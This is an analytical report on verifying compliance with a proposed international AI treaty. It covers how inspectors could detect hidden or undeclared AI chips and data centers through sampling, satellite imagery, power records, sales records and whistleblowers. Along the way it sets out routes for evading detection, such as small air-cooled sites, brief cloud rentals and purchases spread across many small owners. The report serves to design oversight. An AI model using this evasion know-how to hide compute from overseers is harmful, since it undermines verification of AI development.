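*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how nuclear inspectors have faced the same problem for decades. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks their accounts. Inspections originally concentrated on declared sites, and Iraq came close to building a weapon with the help of secret ones. Governments responded in the 1990s with the Additional Protocol, an agreement that lets inspectors visit almost any location in a state that accepts it.

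Even with wider access, inspectors need to know where to look. The IAEA has investigated secret nuclear facilities in four states. Its leads in Syria, North Korea and Iran came mainly from national intelligence agencies, and in Iraq it had special powers after the Gulf War. Uranium enrichment also scatters particles that inspectors can collect by wiping a surface. Chips may be even harder to find because an A100 leaves no such residue.

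Baker argues that even a false declaration is useful, because a detailed lie is easier to disprove. Syria told the IAEA that it had bought the mineral barite to shield radiation-therapy rooms, but the shipping documents listed its use as acid filtration. If a state declared its chips by serial number, inspectors could look for similar contradictions in invoices and repair records.

Inspectors wouldn't have to examine every declared chip. A formula in Baker's appendix gives the size of the random sample they would need:

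chips to examine = log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − M/N)

Here N is the number of chips declared, M is the number missing from their declared places, and p is the chance of picking at least one missing chip. If 32,000 of 635,000 declared A100s were missing, a sample of 45 would have a 90% chance of including at least one of them. If only 1,000 were missing, inspectors would need to examine about 1,460 chips for the same chance. The formula covers only declared chips, so if the state never declared the 32,000, M is zero and no sample will reveal them.

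### How small a site inspectors can find

Ownership records narrow the search, but less for old chips than for new ones. Epoch AI has not traced 4.5 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to a company. Koopmanschap and Barten divide these into 1.12 million in a general category for China and 3.36 million held by a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. They think investigators could trace many of these too, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

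These figures appear to be in H100-equivalents, since they match Epoch AI's total in that unit. All the surviving V100s and A100s come to about 400,000 H100-equivalents, and the unexplained remainder is more than twice that. The count starts in 2022, so a company that bought 5,000 A100s in 2021 would not appear in it, even among the unknown owners.

Inspectors can also look for the buildings that house the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten write that outsiders can usually find a site of 10,000 H100-equivalents because its 10 megawatts of heat require cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on a building of about 2,000 square meters. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels. One with 100 fits in a 12-meter container and needs only ordinary air-conditioning units.

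Old chips give off more heat for the same computing, so about 12,000 A100s (equivalent to only 3,800 H100s) or 16,000 V100s (equivalent to only 2,000) would reach 10 megawatts. Even so, 12,000 A100s running at half of peak speed could perform 10²⁴ operations, the ceiling in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, in about six days.

The 10-megawatt figure rests on a single study of satellite images by the researcher Joshua Clymer. His software identified every data center above that size in his sample and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies with better images might find smaller sites. But Koopmanschap and Barten think that even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could go unnoticed if a state tried to conceal it.

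Electricity records provide a second check if the power company cooperates. A steady 10-megawatt load stands out, but it doesn't show what machines are using the power. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide are at least that size, and smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines can also draw steady power. Inspectors could use the records to choose which buildings to visit.

### The plan to round up existing chips

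Scher and colleagues set out a timetable for registering existing clusters, starting with the largest. The last two columns translate it into A100s:

| Deadline | Cluster size, in H100-equivalents | A100s | Examples from the public lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Over 10,000 | About 32,000 | None |
| Day 10 | Over 1,000 | About 3,200 | Meta's cluster, Leonardo, Perlmutter |
| Day 100 | Over 100 | About 320 | Polaris, Microsoft's Pioneer machines, Delta |
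| Year 2 | Over 16 | 51 | Smaller university clusters |

No A100 cluster on the public lists is large enough for the first deadline, and the smallest might stay unregistered for two years, though A100s that share a site with newer chips could come under monitoring earlier. The treaty text is stricter, giving states 120 days to find and register every covered cluster. Negotiators would have to settle which deadline applied.

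The plan relies first on requiring holders to report their chips. This works as well for a second-hand A100 from 2020 as for a new chip, because the holder doesn't need to know its history. But small holders have to learn that the rule covers them, and reporting won't catch anyone who lies.

Authorities would check the reports against sales records from chipmakers, server makers and distributors. Scher and colleagues rate these records as very useful to domestic authorities for clusters of 1,000 H100-equivalents or more, but only somewhat useful at 100 or below. The records would be even less useful for old chips, because the plan covers only the last few years of sales. If the agreement took effect at the end of 2026, three years of records would miss nearly all A100 sales, while five years would cover about 60% of them and almost no V100 sales. Neither would include later resales.

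Governments could also pay owners to come forward. They could buy chips outright, or offer cheap electricity to owners who keep their chips in a monitored facility. They could buy broken chips at a lower price and certify their destruction. Payment works well for resold chips because it attracts the current holder even if no paperwork survives. Ordinary firms outside China may own roughly 100,000 A100s, which would cost $600 million to $1 billion to buy at $6,000 to $10,000 each. Owners who value secrecy more than the money would not take part.

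A government buying up A100s under this plan would look much like one gathering them for a forbidden training run. To tell the two apart, inspectors would need to match the serial numbers of the chips it bought with those that arrived at declared facilities. The draft requires 14 days' notice and approval before any transfer of AI chips, and lets inspectors watch the transfer. An unannounced shipment of A100s would therefore break the agreement, whatever the state meant to do with them.

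Inspections work for chips of any age, but officials first need a reason to visit the building. The plan suggests interviewing people who build, cool, supply and repair data centers. A cooling engineer, for example, may remember a room full of servers long after the company that bought them has closed.

Baker suggests that states could store chips until they are obsolete or unusable, then destroy them. States might have to store A100s for a long time, since the A100 is still fast enough for a forbidden training run more than six years after its launch.

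### Tracking chips or buildings

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that inspectors should concentrate on chips more than on data centers. They give three reasons:

- A state could probably hide a site with 5,000 H100s, which needs about 6 megawatts, and several such sites might work together on one training run.
- More than 80% of data-center electricity goes to work other than AI, so a search of all data centers would waste effort and intrude on sensitive government sites.
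- Fewer than 20 factories make advanced AI chips, so inspectors can follow each new chip from the start.

The first two reasons also apply to old chips. About 7,000 A100s would use 6 megawatts, and many A100 clusters are much smaller than that. The third reason applies only to new chips. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that, to their knowledge, nobody has centrally tracked the millions of existing AI chips. They favor watching data centers as a second line of defense, but inspectors may have to rely on it more for old chips.

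Some proposals would make chips report their location. In one, a chip exchanges signals with servers around the world, and the response times show the farthest it could be from each server. The chip proves its identity with a secret digital key. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips protect such keys well enough against a determined state, and expect new chips with better security to take at least two years to develop.

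Engineers could instead add a small secure processor to an existing chip and seal both in a tamper-proof enclosure. Scher and Thiergart estimated that development would take one to two years, and production and installation about another year. Because a technician would need physical access to every chip, this method could track A100s that inspectors had already found but could not locate missing ones.

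A software update would reach more machines. Scher and colleagues would require location tracking in any chip that receives new performance or security updates, but they concede that owners could decline the updates. V100 owners would have especially little reason to accept them, since Nvidia's current software no longer supports their chip. None of these proposals would find an old chip if its holder had switched it off or didn't cooperate.

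### People as a source of evidence

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that record the data passing between them, and sensors that measure things such as power use. These mainly show what known chips are doing. To find unknown clusters, inspectors could verify each chip's chain of custody, the record of where it has been and who has owned it. Baker and colleagues say this would be difficult for existing chips, though inspectors might be able to reconstruct the history of many.

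The other three are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and national intelligence work, which all depend on people. They need no new hardware and apply to a V100 as readily as to the latest chip. A large AI project can involve many possible witnesses. Published papers name 287 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini.

Those numbers would be a poor guide to a secret run on old chips, because all three models took far more than 10²⁴ operations and AI systems can now do much of the engineering. Baker and colleagues expect automation to reduce the number of possible witnesses, and they say it is unclear how reliable these methods are. But moving, wiring and cooling thousands of old servers still takes people.

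### The traces of each route

A state could requisition A100s, rent them or buy them slowly. None of the five verification studies compares these three routes, so the comparison below is an inference from the laws and cases described earlier.

| Trace | Requisition | Rental | Slow purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaced customers | Many at once | Few, if the chips were free or contracts had ended | Few, if the sellers were replacing old machines |
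| Staff involved | Officials, company lawyers and engineers | Sales staff and engineers | Sellers, dealers, drivers and installers |
| Contracts and records | Orders, receipts and compensation claims | Contracts, invoices and usage logs | Invoices, payments and serial numbers |
| Prices | Rents may jump as customers look for replacements | Rents may rise | Second-hand prices may rise |
| Transport | None if the chips stay in place | None | Nearly every server moves |
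| Power use | Little change if the chips stay in place and were already busy | Little change if the chips were already busy | Rises at the new site |

Inspectors would probably get their quickest warning of a requisition from displaced customers, since taking 32,000 reserved A100s could cut off more than a hundred customers at once. Some legal powers also require the state to publish the requisition, which would alert inspectors.

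Price movements are weak evidence that a state is gathering chips, because a single withdrawn offer or a change in import rules can also move prices. An inspector could treat a sudden rise as a reason to question dealers, but it wouldn't show who was buying.

Purchases leave better physical evidence. A stock of 32,000 A100s would fill about 1,000 racks if packed as densely as the October lot on eBay, or 50 truckloads at 20 racks per truck. Once installed together, the chips would draw about 27 megawatts, well above the level at which satellites usually reveal a site.

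Rental could leave almost no sign in satellite images, because the servers would stay where they were and their power use might not change. Inspectors would depend on the cloud company's contracts and usage logs. A run of 10²⁴ operations could finish in a little more than two days, so an inspection the following week would find the machines doing ordinary work, although the company would still have an invoice for the run.

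Baker and colleagues also suggest financial audits. Buying 32,000 A100s, or renting them for a year, would cost well over $100 million. Auditors might notice payments that large more easily in a company's accounts than in a large defense budget. Renting the chips for only a few days would cost much less and be harder to notice.

### An example: four large owners or 320 small ones

Suppose a state wants to buy 32,000 A100s and move them to one site. It could approach four cloud companies that each have 8,000 chips, spread over a total of 25 buildings, or 320 university departments and firms that each have 100.

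The staff numbers are assumptions. They include 15 managers, lawyers and engineers for each cloud company, plus four technicians at each building. For each small owner, they include one person to approve the sale, one to handle the paperwork and one to disconnect the servers. Each sale produces a contract and a payment record, and each building produces a shipping record and a change to its equipment list.

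| | Four large owners | 320 small owners |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings | 25 | 320 |
| Sellers' staff involved | 160 | 960 |
| Contracts and payment records | 8 | 640 |
| Shipping records and equipment lists | 50 | 640 |
| Total records | 58 | 1,280 |

If each person independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of reporting the sale to inspectors, the chance of at least one report would be 15% with the large owners and 62% with the small ones. If each person's chance were one in a hundred, the figures would be 80% and almost 100%. The individual chances are invented to show how the number of people affects the result, and people in the same organization may not decide independently.

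The comparison also treats all witnesses as equally well informed. A cloud executive who sells 8,000 A100s to one buyer knows the sale is unusual. Staff at a department that sells 100 to a dealer see an ordinary disposal of old equipment, so they may have nothing to report. Inspectors would have to collect the records of many sales to see a pattern.

With the large owners, inspectors would have fewer witnesses but a much better starting point, because they could ask four companies for their inventories and check a sample of serial numbers. Under Scher and colleagues' timetable, many of the small owners might not be on any register for up to two years, so their chips could change hands before inspectors had a baseline. Checking all 320 would also take a lot of work. For comparison, the IAEA monitors just over 700 declared nuclear facilities worldwide, and its verification budget in 2022 was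 about $150 million.

A state would have trouble gathering 32,000 chips from small owners unnoticed. In the United States, that is about a sixth of the A100s that may belong to anyone other than the five hyperscalers. Dealers would probably notice the demand, and inspectors could learn more from a few large dealers than from hundreds of sellers. Whichever owners the state chose, the chips would end up at the same 27-megawatt site, and inspectors could ask why it was missing from the declaration.
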